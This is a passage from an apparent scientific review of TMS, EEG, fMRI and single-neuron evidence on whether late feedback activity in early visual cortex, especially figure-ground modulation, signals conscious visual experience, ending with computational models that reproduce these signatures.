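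Participants pressed one of three buttons to say which display they had seen. On most trials they received two TMS pulses over V1 and V2, 23 milliseconds apart, at about 85% of the strength needed to cause a phosphene. Thirteen people took part, each over seven or eight sessions. Two could barely recognise stacks even without TMS, which left 11 for the analysis. Wokke and colleagues also recorded EEG and subtracted the response to frames from the response to stacks to isolate activity related to the extra surface. Without TMS, this difference appeared between 227 and 313 milliseconds.

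| Time of the two pulses | Recognising frames | Recognising stacks | EEG difference between stacks and frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96–119 ms | Worse | Worse | Absent |
| 156–179 ms | Unaffected | Unaffected | Present |
| 236–259 ms | Unaffected | Worse | Not measurable, because of interference from the pulses |

After the latest pulses, people mistook stacks for frames more often. They still saw a figure, but often failed to see its interior as a separate surface. Seven participants also did the task with the coil tilted away from the head, so that it clicked without stimulating the brain. This slowed their responses as much as real TMS but did not affect their accuracy.

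Wokke and colleagues attribute the effect of the earliest pulses to disrupted border detection. The errors fit this poorly, because those pulses did not make people mistake figures for the homogeneous display more often. People confused frames with stacks instead, so the earliest pulses, too, may have interfered mainly with surfaces. The better evidence for disrupted border detection is that the EEG difference between figures and the homogeneous display disappeared after the earliest pulses. Wokke and colleagues advise caution about that result, because it came so close in time to the electrical interference.

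The latest pulses came more than 100 milliseconds after FGM begins in monkeys, when attention also affects V1. The experiment did not control attention, and Wokke and colleagues acknowledge that stacks may have attracted more of it. Pulses at intermediate times had no effect on stacks or frames. They think this gap suggests that V1 and V2 later receive feedback, because slow horizontal connections would need time to integrate the picture. They add that confirming this would require stimulating higher areas too.

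Early visual cortex helps separate surfaces long after the feedforward sweep. A global workspace theorist can accept this, because participants reported which display they saw, not how clearly they saw it. To connect late activity with experience in particular, experimenters need to show that a late magnetic pulse spares unconscious vision.

### Whether unconscious vision needs late activity too

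If RPT is right that the feedforward sweep is unconscious, an early pulse should abolish both conscious and unconscious vision, while a late pulse should abolish only conscious vision. Testing this requires measuring the effects of stimuli that people say they did not see.

Hurme, Koivisto and colleagues (2017), in *Early processing in primary visual cortex*, used the fact that people react faster to two dots than to one, even when they are aware of only one. Participants pressed a button as soon as any dot appeared, then said how many they had seen. On some trials there were two dots and TMS hid one. If people confidently reported a single dot but responded faster than when there was only one, the hidden dot must have affected them. The same group repeated the test with moving dots in *V1 activity during feedforward and early feedback processing* (2019), and with coloured patches in an experiment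 published in 2020.

In *Unconscious Priming Requires Early Visual Cortex at Specific Temporal Phases of Processing*, Persuh and Ro (2013) showed people a small semicircle facing left or right for 10 milliseconds, then a large one 160 milliseconds after the small one first appeared. People reported the large one's direction faster if the small one had faced the same way. Persuh and Ro tested whether this priming remained when a magnetic pulse prevented people from seeing the small semicircle.

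Koenig and Ro (2019), in *Dissociations of conscious and unconscious perception in TMS-induced blindsight*, showed participants a horizontal or vertical line for 10 milliseconds, then asked them to say whether they had seen it and to guess its orientation. Some patients with damage to V1 can locate or identify things they say they cannot see, an ability called blindsight. Researchers call a similar result in healthy people TMS-induced blindsight.

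| What people failed to see | Evidence that it affected them | SOAs at which TMS removed the effect | SOAs at which the effect survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second dot | Faster response | 60 ms | 90 ms |
| A second group of moving dots | Faster response | 45, 60, 90 and 105 ms | None |
| A second coloured patch | Faster response | 90 ms, the only one tested | None |
| A small semicircle | Faster response to a matching shape | 5, 25, 65, 85 and 105 ms | 45 ms |
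| A line | Correct guesses about its orientation | None | All those tested, from 55 to 155 ms |

Only the first row shows the pattern that RPT predicts, and that support is weaker than it looks. With the pulse at 90 milliseconds, the unseen dot made people about 9 milliseconds faster. But in *The Role of Primary Visual Cortex in Unconscious Visual Processing*, a thesis that brings the three experiments together, Hurme (2020) points out that the pulse at 60 milliseconds hid the dot less often than the one at 90. A pulse that blocked the feedforward sweep should have hidden it more often. The unseen dot's effect at 60 milliseconds also varied widely between people, so the average may conceal an effect in some of them.

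The results for motion and colour suggest that unconscious vision often needs late activity as well. Hurme offers some reasons why they might differ from the result for simple dots. The later tasks were harder, because people had to respond to moving or coloured items and ignore others. V1 may also process colour more slowly, so a pulse at 90 milliseconds could have disrupted the feedforward sweep. A consensus paper, *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the brain*, supports this somewhat, reporting that TMS suppresses faint colourless stimuli about 40 milliseconds earlier than faint coloured ones.

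In the same tasks, a visual mask gave a different result from TMS. Moving dots hidden by a mask still sped up people's responses by about 18 milliseconds, and masked colours had a similar effect. Tapia and Beck (2014), in *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness*, draw parallels between masks and TMS pulses and propose that both can affect feedforward and feedback signals. But if a mask and a late pulse only interrupted feedback to V1, they should have spared the same unconscious processing. Either the pulse disrupts more than feedback or the mask leaves some feedback intact.

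Persuh and Ro draw a stronger conclusion from priming, arguing that if an unseen shape also needs feedback to influence behaviour, feedback cannot be sufficient for conscious vision. But their pulses were strong and may have disrupted much more than feedback. Lamme could also reply that people experienced the small semicircle without being able to report it, but then none of these experiments could support him either, since they all rely on reports.

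Koenig and Ro's result also poses a problem for RPT. Detection was worst with pulses at 65 to 75 and 95 to 105 milliseconds, which they associate mainly with feedforward and feedback activity, respectively. Guessing stayed above chance throughout, but the earlier pulses should have reduced it to chance if unconscious vision depended on the feedforward sweep through V1. Koenig and Ro therefore suggest that people used a pathway from the thalamus to higher visual areas that bypasses V1.

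The main objection is that some participants may have seen the line faintly. Hurme notes that people who have to answer yes or no may say no to a vague impression that still helps them guess. Silvanto reports that the evidence for this kind of unconscious discrimination disappeared when researchers separated people's sensitivity from their willingness to say yes. Koenig and Ro reply that a reluctance to say yes would not appear at only some SOAs. But such reluctance matters most when an impression is faint, and the pulses presumably made the line faintest at those SOAs.

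### Larger and more recent experiments

Most of these studies were small. Persuh and Ro analysed 12 people, and Koenig and Ro 16. Allen, Viola and colleagues (*Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness*, 2020) tested 50 and published their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants looked for a faint arrow and guessed its direction even if they had not seen it. Every active trial included a pulse at 110 milliseconds, and most had a second at 30, 70, 150 or 190 milliseconds.

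The earlier extra pulses impaired both conscious and unconscious vision more than the later ones did. Conscious detection, measured as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, was 0.06 lower. Guesses about arrows that people said they had not seen were about 3 percentage points less accurate, though the evidence for this was weaker. Allen and colleagues conclude that the feedforward and recurrent phases do not correspond neatly to unconscious and conscious vision. Unplanned analyses suggested that the later pulses affected how willing people were to report an arrow.

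They also tested Ned Block's prediction that phenomenal experience depends on recurrent processing. They counted trials in which people reported seeing the arrow but got its direction wrong, treating these as a sign of experience without full access. On his account, late pulses should have made such trials rarer, but the timing of the extra pulse had no detectable effect on how often they occurred.

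Lamme can explain much of this. Recurrent processing depends on input from the feedforward sweep, so an early pulse that damages the sweep should impair conscious vision too. The pulse at 110 milliseconds may already have disrupted most of the recurrent processing, leaving little for a later pulse to disrupt. The count of wrong directions is also a crude measure of phenomenal experience, because it includes answers from people who mistook noise for an arrow.

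In *Causal disconnectomics of motion perception networks* (Raffin, Salamanca-Giron and colleagues, 2025), 16 people judged which way dots were moving while inside a brain scanner. TMS over early visual areas impaired their judgements if it began 60 milliseconds after the motion appeared, but not if it began at 100. TMS over MT impaired them whether it began early or late. Each burst lasted 200 milliseconds, so the one that began at 60 also covered the period when feedback arrives. The result seems to count against a late role for V1, but it may mean only that the start of the sweep matters most for this task.

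Combining TMS with EEG could show what happens in the brain when a pulse removes awareness but leaves some unconscious vision, and *Neural Correlates of Visual Awareness and Unconscious Visual Processing* (Zhang and Ro, 2026) describes such an experiment. After each pulse, people report whether they saw the orientation of a stimulus and what the orientation was. Comparing correct answers with and without awareness should reveal activity related to awareness, and comparing correct and incorrect answers without awareness should reveal activity related to unconscious vision. The conference abstract, from March 2026, gives the design and predictions but no results.

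### Seeing without V1

Even the location of the effect is uncertain. Much of human V1 lies inside a fold on the inner surface of the brain, where pulses reach it poorly. According to *Characterization of Visual Percepts Evoked by Noninvasive Stimulation*, pulses over the back of the head may act mainly on V2 and V3. Silvanto agrees that the pulses affect these areas but thinks the loss of vision usually comes from V1, because damage to V2 alone has subtler effects. Kammer adds that pulses may act on the fibres that bring visual signals to the cortex, in which case they could interrupt feedforward input regardless of their effect on feedback.

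GY, a patient who had lost almost all of V1 in his left hemisphere, was blind in most of the right half of his visual field. In 2000, Alan Cowey and Walsh found that he saw a phosphene when they stimulated V5 on the healthy side, but not when they stimulated it on the damaged side. This seemed to strongly support the view that V5 activity must return to V1 before it can produce an experience.

In later experiments, however, when Silvanto and colleagues stimulated V5 on both sides at once, GY saw a phosphene that extended into his blind field. After he had looked at a coloured display with his healthy field, the whole phosphene appeared in colour. He saw a phosphene in his blind field only when the pulse to the healthy hemisphere was strong enough to cause one in his healthy field, so V1 in that hemisphere may have been essential.

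The case of patient SL is harder to reconcile with the view that experience needs V1. She lacked V1 on one side but saw phosphenes when experimenters stimulated the parietal cortex on that side, and she described them much as healthy people did. *The Glamor of Old-Style Single-Case Studies in the Neuroimaging Era* reports that EEG linked the phosphenes to early activity in the parietal cortex itself, and that another patient with V1 damage gave similar results. SL's brain may have reorganised after the injury, but feedback to the missing V1 cannot explain her phosphenes.

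These cases fit Lamme's current view, on which loops among higher areas may be enough for experience. They are harder to reconcile with using late V1 activity as a general test of experience. *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* (de Graaf and Sack, 2014) distinguishes activity that an experience requires, activity that constitutes it and activity that follows from it. If disrupting late V1 activity stops people from seeing something, that activity is not merely a consequence of the experience. But it may not constitute the experience, since a pulse would have the same effect if V1 only helped higher areas produce it.

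### Simulating a pulse

To repeat these experiments in an emulation, modellers would need to simulate the magnetic stimulation as well as the visual system. They would first have to calculate the electric field throughout the cortex from the position of the coil, the shape of the head and the folds of the brain. In Raffin and colleagues' experiment, the field near its strongest point was between 73 and 112 volts per metre. The modellers would then need to know how the field affects neurons, which depends partly on the direction and shape of each axon. An emulation that represented neurons only by their connections and firing rates might omit these details.

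Switching off the emulated V1 at 100 milliseconds would imitate the optogenetic silencing used in mice rather than TMS, though it would be much simpler than simulating a TMS pulse. A pulse might hide a figure by silencing neurons, making them fire at random or triggering inhibition that lasts tens of milliseconds. Silencing would remove FGM altogether, whereas random firing could leave the average difference between figure and background intact but make it too noisy to use on a single trial. The human experiments did not record individual neurons, so they cannot show which of these mechanisms an emulation should reproduce.

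The effect of a pulse also depends on what the brain is doing. Raffin and colleagues found that TMS increased the blood-oxygen signal in the stimulated area by an amount that depended on the context. Kammer cites recordings from cats in which a single pulse affected V1 neurons for seconds. A model that subtracted a fixed amount of firing from every neuron for 50 milliseconds would miss both the dependence on context and the longer-lasting effects.

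Modellers should therefore fit the pulse model to other data, such as the EEG response to a pulse when nothing is on the screen and the strength at which the original person starts to see phosphenes. With the pulse model fixed, the emulation should do several things without further adjustment:

- fail to identify faint letters when a pulse comes at about 100 milliseconds, and over a wider range of SOAs when the pulse is stronger
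- report a moving phosphene after a strong pulse to V5, and a weaker sense of motion if a weak pulse to V1 follows 10 to 40 milliseconds later
- mistake stacks for frames more often after pulses at 236 to 259 milliseconds, while still recognising frames
- show these effects at the same SOAs as the original person, since the most effective SOA differs between people

In the emulation, modellers could also apply the simulated field to V1 alone, then to V2 and V3 alone, which no coil can do. If the late pulses disrupted stacks only when applied to V2 and V3, this would suggest that the human results provide little evidence about late activity in V1.

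## Whether the late signal follows experience or attention, performance and report

A mask or a magnetic pulse that makes vision fail may disturb much more than the late signal. But monkeys sometimes miss a figure in plain view without any such interference. If figure-ground modulation (FGM) is a signature of experience, it should disappear on those trials too, and it does. However, a monkey that misses a figure has also failed the task and made no eye movement, and it may have been inattentive. FGM might therefore follow attention, performance or report instead of experience.

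### Figures that monkeys miss

In *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001), Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme recorded from V1 while monkeys looked for textured squares that could appear in different places. The monkeys reported a square by looking at it. According to *Integration*, a 2015 review by Lamme, 20% of trials contained no square, and the monkeys had learned to keep their eyes still on those trials. They also kept their eyes still on about 8% of the trials with a square, as if they had seen nothing. On those trials, figure-ground modulation (FGM) was completely absent. The loss was confined to V1's response after 100 milliseconds.

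The trials without a square make a miss easier to interpret. If every trial had contained a square, a monkey that kept still had probably stopped doing the task. Because some trials had none, keeping still was the correct response whenever the screen looked uniform. The experiment also avoids a weakness of masking, because the picture was the same whether or not the monkey found the square.

The monkeys might still have seen some of the missed squares and decided not to respond. If they often did, some FGM should have remained in the average over misses, so its absence suggests that they rarely did. It is hard to say how rarely, because there were few misses to average. In a hypothetical session of 1,000 trials, 800 would contain a square and the monkey would miss 64 of them. An average over those 64 trials would be more than three times as noisy as one over the other 736, and could hide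 a weak signal.

Planning an eye movement to the square might also raise firing in V1. Supèr and colleagues report further results indicating that the late activity comes after purely sensory processing but before the decision and the movement. Other recordings show FGM in monkeys that are only holding their gaze on a fixed point, which supports the view that it doesn't depend on planning an eye movement.

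Attention is harder to rule out. It strengthens the late response much more than the first burst, so a lapse in attention that began before the picture appeared could weaken FGM, leave the burst intact and make the monkey miss the square. In experiments that timed the effects of attention, they started at about 200 milliseconds, too late to explain the beginning of FGM, but those experiments did not involve lapses. Wokke and colleagues cite several studies in which FGM occurred independently of attention, and one with a conflicting result.

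Training may also affect the late signal. In another experiment, V1 neurons in two monkeys showed little sensitivity to an odd shape among others until the animals learned a task that required finding it. The monkeys could presumably see the odd shape before then. If so, some late signals in V1 depend on whether a figure matters to the animal as well as on whether the animal sees it.

### Anaesthesia

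In *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (1998), Lamme and his colleagues used figures that differed from their backgrounds in orientation or motion. In awake monkeys, the extra firing covered roughly the area that a person would see as the figure. Anaesthesia abolished the extra firing but left the neurons' selectivity for features intact.

This shows that feature detectors in V1 can work without whatever FGM depends on. It is weaker evidence about experience, because an anaesthetised monkey has lost arousal and attention along with any experience of the square. The drug may also act on feedback directly, in which case FGM and consciousness could disappear together without either depending on the other.

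*Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches*, a 2020 study of V4, discusses this possibility. Isoflurane, the anaesthetic used in the V1 experiment, affects feedforward and feedback connections differently in rodent auditory cortex. The monkeys in the V4 study received fentanyl, a painkiller that does not cause loss of consciousness at the doses used. Their V4 neurons still distinguished figure from ground weakly, starting at 79 milliseconds. One would expect this if the signal depended on consciousness, but the signal could also have survived because V4 needs less feedback than V1 does. Giving both drugs to the same animals while recording from both areas would help separate these explanations.

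### Figures that cancel between the eyes

When Zipser and colleagues hid the square by giving the two eyes opposite tilts, FGM disappeared without any change in the monkey's state, so arousal is an unlikely explanation for FGM.

A simpler explanation is that the two pictures cancelled out before any circuit compared figure with background. A V1 neuron with input from both eyes would receive one segment of each tilt wherever its receptive field lay. A circuit that only compared neighbouring textures in the combined input would therefore detect no difference and produce no FGM, whether or not FGM is related to experience.

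A human version of the experiment partly answers this. In *Integration*, Fahrenfort and colleagues made textured faces that cancelled in the same way, and compared them with similar displays in which the face stayed visible. Activity in the fusiform face area, a region of higher visual cortex that responds to faces, differed between faces and other images equally in both conditions. A program trained to recognise visible faces from brain activity could also recognise invisible ones. So information about the face survived the combination of the two pictures and reached higher visual cortex. With visible faces, however, activity in the face area was more closely coupled to activity in earlier areas, the EEG showed more synchronised rhythms, and there was FGM.

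This is good evidence that the brain can categorise an image without FGM or experience. It is less clear that experience accounts for the difference, since a face that people can see also attracts attention and lets them do the task. The fMRI measure shows that activity in two areas rose and fell together, but cannot show which way signals travelled between them.

Other experiments with conflicting images give a reason for caution about V1. In binocular flash suppression, one eye sees a picture for a while, then the other eye suddenly receives a different one, and the first picture disappears from view. In awake monkeys, V1 firing changes slightly in line with what the animal should be seeing. Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, found that a small change also occurs under anaesthesia. *Continuous flash suppression responses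 in mouse visual cortex*, published in July 2026, reports strong suppression across 127 neurons in anaesthetised mice shown a related display. A signal can therefore accompany seeing in an awake animal and still occur when the animal presumably sees nothing. FGM does better on this test because anaesthesia abolishes it.

### Edges, surfaces and backgrounds

Experimenters have also tested which components of FGM depend on awareness in people. They used fMRI to compare V1's response to figures defined by orientation when people could see them and when they could not. They measured how strongly the figures drew attention by testing whether people responded better to something that appeared where a figure had been.

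The edge component was the same for visible and invisible figures. The other two components, filling-in at the centre and suppression of the background, were much stronger when people could see the figure. This agrees with the lesion result in monkeys, where only the edge signal was spared, and is another reason to disregard edge signals when looking for signs of experience.

The source of the awareness-dependent components is a bigger problem for recurrent processing theory (RPT). A statistical analysis of how brain areas influence one another traced the filling-in to feedback from the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements and attention, and the background suppression to feedback from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. It found no sign that interactions within V1 produced either effect. If that is right, the part of the signal that varies with awareness comes from the frontal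 areas that workspace and higher-order theorists consider important.

The inference is fragile because fMRI is slow and such analyses depend on which areas and connections the model includes. The frontal feedback might also reflect attention. A visible figure attracts attention, the frontal eye field directs it, and V1 then responds more strongly, possibly after the person has seen the figure.

### Late activity tied to report in mice

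*The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* (Ciceri, Oude Lohuis and colleagues, 2024) uses data from two tasks in which mouse V1 responded early to a stimulus, then again later if the mouse reported it. In one task, stripes drifted across the whole screen and mice licked a spout when the orientation changed. In the other, from another laboratory, mice turned a wheel to bring the patch with the higher contrast to the centre.

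Frontal cortex seems to start this second wave. Signals related to detection appear there before they appear in sensory areas, and an earlier experiment showed that the wave in V1 needs activity in a secondary motor area, which many researchers count as part of the mouse's prefrontal cortex. Switching off single connections quickly and completely would help show how the signal gets back to V1, but current methods cannot do this well, so Ciceri and colleagues built a small model with three areas: V1, posterior parietal cortex and prefrontal cortex.

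Each area contains one excitatory and one inhibitory population. The average firing rate u of an excitatory population changes according to

τ · du/dt = −βu + F(local input + input from the other two areas + visual input)

The term −βu makes firing die away without input. F is an S-shaped function, so input has little effect until it approaches a threshold and a large effect beyond it. The constant τ sets how quickly the population responds, and is 30 milliseconds for V1, 38 for prefrontal cortex and 200 for parietal cortex. Only V1 receives visual input. Connection strengths between areas come from counts of neuronal projections in mice. The connection to V1 from parietal cortex is several times stronger than the direct connection from prefrontal cortex.

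With a visual input of medium strength, the late wave appeared on some runs and not on others, depending on tiny random differences in initial activity. Similarly, a mouse sometimes reports a stimulus and sometimes misses it. By weakening or cutting connections, Ciceri and colleagues found that prefrontal cortex was necessary for the late wave in V1 but acted only through parietal cortex, which could block the wave.

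The model's other parameters were adjusted by hand until it resembled the recordings, so the result shows that a circuit with these connections could work this way, not that a mouse's brain does. The result also concerns late V1 activity in a broad sense, since neither task required the mice to separate a textured figure from a textured background. Reporting also involves licking or turning a wheel, and the prospect of a reward.

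Still, it shows why "late V1 activity" is too broad to serve as a signature of experience. On Lamme's account, a late wave that depends on prefrontal cortex would indicate access, so it would be of little use for detecting experiences that an animal cannot report. An emulation could show either this wave or FGM without the other, and a measure of total late firing would not distinguish the two cases.

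### Comparing experiences at equal performance

Most of these experiments are open to Fleming's objection to masking, since the animals or people also did better at the task when they saw the figure. One way to meet it is to adjust two different stimuli until people perform equally well on both but report seeing one more clearly. Lau and Passingham did this with fMRI and found that prefrontal cortex was more active when people were more aware. The weakness of this method is that the stimuli differ physically. *EEG-microstate dependent emergence of perceptual awareness* (2014) describes an alternative: repeat one stimulus many times and compare the correct answers given with awareness to those given without it.

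Processing can differ even when accuracy in this sense is equal. Suppose people who say they saw nothing choose correctly between two orientations 60% of the time. They might have enough information to choose correctly on 20% of trials and guess on the rest, getting another 40% of all trials right by chance. Two thirds of their correct answers would then be luck. A larger late signal on the aware trials might only mean that the brain had processed the stimulus successfully on more of them.

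The collaboration between supporters of RPT and higher-order theories applies the first method to FGM. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *An Adversarial Collaboration to Test Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories* lists a grant of about $3.2 million that began in December 2020. Lamme represents RPT. Richard Brown represents the theory that an experience is a higher-order representation of a sensory representation, and Hakwan Lau represents perceptual reality monitoring, which holds that the brain must also judge that a sensory signal reflects the world. The leaders of each theory proposed experiments that could falsify the opposing theory by separating experience from the brain activity that the opposing theory identifies with it.

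The experiment on RPT is the one about peripheral vision, and researchers call the excess of experience that it looks for subjective inflation. This is easiest to explain with two quantities from signal detection theory. Let H be the proportion of trials with a figure on which a person says "yes", and A the proportion of trials without one on which they also say "yes". The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

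sensitivity = z(H) − z(A)

criterion = −[z(H) + z(A)] / 2

Sensitivity measures how well someone tells the two kinds of trial apart. A lower criterion means that they say "yes" more readily. In this invented example, the person is equally sensitive in both places:

| Location of the figure | "Yes" when it is there | "Yes" when it is not | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of vision | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
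| Periphery | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

*How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, a review from September 2026, cites an experiment by Solovey and colleagues in which people used a more liberal criterion for peripheral stimuli at matched sensitivity. Others have found the same for unattended stimuli and for the colour of pedestrians' clothes in a driving simulator. Block says that the collaboration's early results also show inflation.

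Inflation would be a problem for RPT if peripheral figures looked clearer than central ones while visual cortex separated both equally well from the background. But a person might say "yes" more readily to peripheral figures without experiencing anything more. The same review describes a model by Winter and Peters in which inflation arises because the brain misjudges how noisy its peripheral signals are. Noisier signals cross a fixed threshold more often by chance, so a person who does not allow for the noise will report more figures that are not there. The model explains people's answers, but it does not settle whether they have illusory experiences or only answer inaccurately.

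Inflation also varies with the task. People who categorise whole scenes are overconfident about their peripheral vision, while people who judge the orientation of small patterns tend to be underconfident. *An embarrassment of richnesses* (2024) points out that someone who wrongly reports a pattern in the periphery may be experiencing a pattern where there is a plain background, so the error does not show that peripheral experience is sparse.

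The fMRI part of the project tests FGM directly. Participants saw four patches of texture, one in each quarter of the screen, any of which could contain an oval. A cue indicated which quarter to attend to, and participants reported the orientation of the oval there and how visible it was. The experimenters varied the length of the line segments to produce five levels of strength, calibrated for each person, with the same luminance at every level. Fifteen people took part in Boston and 12 in Irvine.

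By May 2026 the collaboration had presented two results. Olsson and colleagues found that about half the voxels responded more to figures and the rest responded less. Both effects were numerically largest in V1 and grew modestly as the figures became stronger. Every theory predicts that growth, since stronger figures are easier both to judge and to see. Epstein, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *Attention enhances figure-ground segmentation signals in visual cortex*, found that attention raised the response to figures where it was already higher and lowered it where it was already lower.

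So FGM measured with fMRI depends partly on attention. Because fMRI is slow, this dependence could come entirely from the later attentional effect seen in monkey recordings, with the first figure signal unchanged. The experiment was designed to compare figures that people judged equally well but saw with different clarity, but neither presentation makes that comparison.

If FGM follows performance and not visibility, that will count against RPT, although Lamme could still say that inflated reports are mistaken descriptions of an ordinary experience. That reply would protect the theory, but it would also mean that the experiment can't test it.

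The other half of the project tests higher-order theories. People watch a picture that changes so slowly that they often miss the change, and the experimenters test whether prefrontal activity still follows what people see when they exclude tasks and reports from the comparison. An early behavioural paper found that people who missed the change had two memories of the picture, a precise but short-lived one and a coarse but lasting one. Templeton World Charity Foundation quotes the director as saying that this does not decide between the theories.

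### Recordings from higher areas in people

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in patients' brains for medical reasons, which lets researchers record from people who can describe what they see. In *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025) recorded from four such patients. The lateral occipital complex is a part of visual cortex well beyond V1 that responds to shapes and objects.

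Vanhoyland and colleagues showed patients a picture for 16 milliseconds, followed after a variable delay by a patterned mask. At the two recording sites where neurons could distinguish such brief pictures, neurons selective for a category responded 59% and 42% more strongly to its pictures when the patients perceived them. Across all responsive neurons, the difference between perceived and unperceived pictures began after 95 milliseconds at one site and 165 at the other. Activity just before the picture did not predict whether the patient would see it, which counts against lapses of attention as the explanation. The mask remains a problem because patients saw more pictures at longer delays, though the researchers reduced it by comparing trials with similar delays.

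Patients also viewed a different picture with each eye. Although the images on the screen stayed the same, most of the neurons' activity followed whichever picture the patient was seeing. When perception switched on its own, the activity began to indicate the new picture about 1.5 seconds before the patient reported the switch. In comparable experiments on monkeys, only about 20% of V1 neurons follow what the animal reports, compared with 60 to 90% in inferotemporal cortex, one of the highest visual areas.

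These proportions come from rivalry between two pictures and do not apply to FGM, which Lamme found in almost every V1 cell. But a signature of visual experience in general ought to work for rivalry too, and during rivalry V1 activity tracks experience much less well than activity in higher visual areas does. This is compatible with RPT, since Lamme now allows that loops among higher areas may be enough for experience.

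Prefrontal cortex is a rival candidate. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports recordings in which prefrontal activity distinguished seen from unseen stripes 200 to 300 milliseconds after they appeared, even after the experimenters controlled for movement. This is later than the first differences in Vanhoyland's patients. The timing fits the idea that visual cortex determines what a person sees and frontal cortex then uses it, but it fits equally well with the idea that the experience begins only when frontal cortex becomes involved. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace*, a large test of the workspace theory and integrated information theory, found that prefrontal cortex carried only limited information about some aspects of what people were seeing, which is a problem for the second idea.

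Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, review 37 articles based on human recordings of this kind and report no consensus on whether prefrontal areas belong among the correlates of consciousness. They warn that differences between seen and unseen trials can reflect what comes before an experience, such as arousal and attention, or what comes after it, such as preparing a report. Experiments without reports address the second problem better than the first. Electrodes are scarce in occipital cortex because surgeons place them where they suspect seizures begin, so these recordings provide little evidence about late activity in V1 itself.

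### Figures that people fail to report

If figure-ground modulation is sufficient for experience, it should never occur without experience. Experiments on inattention come closest to testing this, because they leave the image intact while limiting what people notice.

When two targets follow each other quickly, people often miss the second, which is called the attentional blink. *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* compared this with masking, after matching how well people performed. Feedforward processing did not differ. But between 140 and 250 milliseconds, the EEG contained more information about which elements lined up and about an illusory shape during the blink than during masking. The experimenters attribute this to local recurrent processing, which masking disrupts but the blink leaves intact. The processing that RPT identifies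 with experience therefore differed between the two conditions even though performance was equally poor.

Inattentional blindness gives a similar result. People absorbed in a task often fail to notice something unexpected on the screen. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) cites experiments in which their brains still showed the usual signs of separating figures from background. A workspace theorist would conclude that this processing can happen without experience. But the study found that people who denied noticing a stimulus could answer questions about its features better than chance, and it argues that they may have been dimly aware of it.

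Both readings fit the data, but they differ over whether to believe people who say they saw nothing. More recordings of the same kind will not settle that disagreement. So researchers have neither shown that figure-ground modulation is sufficient for experience nor found a case that clearly shows it is insufficient.

The evidence that FGM is necessary is better, but only for a narrow class of figures. In an intact, awake monkey, the extra firing at the centre of a textured square disappears whenever the animal fails to find the square, whatever the cause. No alternative explanation fits all the experiments equally well. Arousal explains the anaesthesia result but not the cancelled figures, and planned eye movements cannot explain FGM in monkeys that are only fixating. Attention and success at the task explain more of the results. The signal may therefore be necessary for separating a textured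 surface from its background, and experience of the surface may depend on that separation.

Beyond such surfaces, the case for necessity is weak. Monkeys with lesions could still detect textured figures after losing the centre signal, perhaps by using the edges. People with damage to V1 have seen phosphenes that feedback to the missing tissue cannot explain. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (2026), a cue shown after a masked word could make people aware of the word when its sensory trace had gone. If the mask had disrupted the loops in early visual cortex, as RPT supposes, people became conscious of the word without those loops. A supporter of RPT could propose that the cue restarted loops in higher areas, but it is unclear what those loops would add, since the brain had already processed the word unconsciously.

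## Models that already reproduce the signatures

Some small computer models also produce figure-ground modulation (FGM), and in some of them it disappears when a mask follows the figure. Others reproduce the effects of masks or magnetic pulses on vision without representing any figures. The models have between 1,000 and several hundred thousand simulated neurons. Hardly anyone would say these models see, so they show how much of the pattern can arise without experience.

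### A trained network with feedback

Papale, Williford and colleagues (2025), in *Modulatory feedback determines attentional object segmentation*, trained a network to pick out objects in cluttered pictures. Its five areas are named after areas in the monkey brain, with an added "m" for "model": V1m, V2m, V4m, ITm (inferotemporal cortex) and FCm (frontal cortex). V1m has 20 kinds of unit at each position in a 56-by-56 grid covering the picture. V2m and V4m have coarser grids and more kinds of unit. FCm has only 12 units, one for each object the network can recognise: the digits 0 to 9, a square and a rectangle.

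Each picture contained one to three of these objects on a background of tilted line segments. Only the tilt of their own segments set the squares and rectangles apart, as in Lamme's displays. The network processes a picture in three steps:

1. Signals pass up from V1m to FCm, which estimates which objects are present.
2. The modellers choose an object for the network to attend to, and FCm sends back only the signal for that object.
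3. In each lower area, the returning signal strengthens or weakens the responses of units that the picture has already activated.

In V1m, V2m and V4m, the third step follows the rule

bᵢ = max(0, aᵢ(zᵢ₊₁ + βᵢ))

cᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activity of a feedforward unit in layer i, zᵢ₊₁ is the signal returning from the layer above, and βᵢ is a number the network learns. The matching feedback unit has activity bᵢ and sends the difference, cᵢ, to the layer below.

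Suppose β is 1 and a feedforward unit has an activity of 2. Without feedback, b is also 2 and c is 0. A feedback signal of 0.5 raises b to 3 and c to 1. If the feedforward unit is silent, b stays at 0 however strong the feedback is. Feedback can therefore only change an existing response, which is how feedback to V1 usually seems to work.

Papale and colleagues trained the feedforward connections to recognise the objects. They then fixed those connections and trained the feedback connections to give every pixel of the chosen object an activity of 1. The network labelled fewer than 0.1% of background elements as part of the object.

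To get a time course, the researchers let activity advance by one connection per time step and averaged the responses to 1,000 pictures. V1m units gave an initial burst, which was largest at the edge of the square and slightly larger for the figure than for the background. Later, attention to the square raised the response at its centre. When the network attended to a digit instead, figure-ground modulation was stronger at the square's border than at its centre, as in monkeys that ignore the figure.

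The model roughly fits the monkey recordings if each time step stands for about 66 milliseconds. In those recordings, the figure signal starts about 60 milliseconds (roughly one step) after the first response, and the effect of attention starts about 160 milliseconds (roughly two and a half steps) after the first response. With steps this long, the model can match little more than the order of events. The architecture largely fixes that order, because a signal that has to reach FCm and return will arrive after one that returns from a lower level. It is also unclear what a step represents, since feedback axons take much less than 66 milliseconds to carry a signal.

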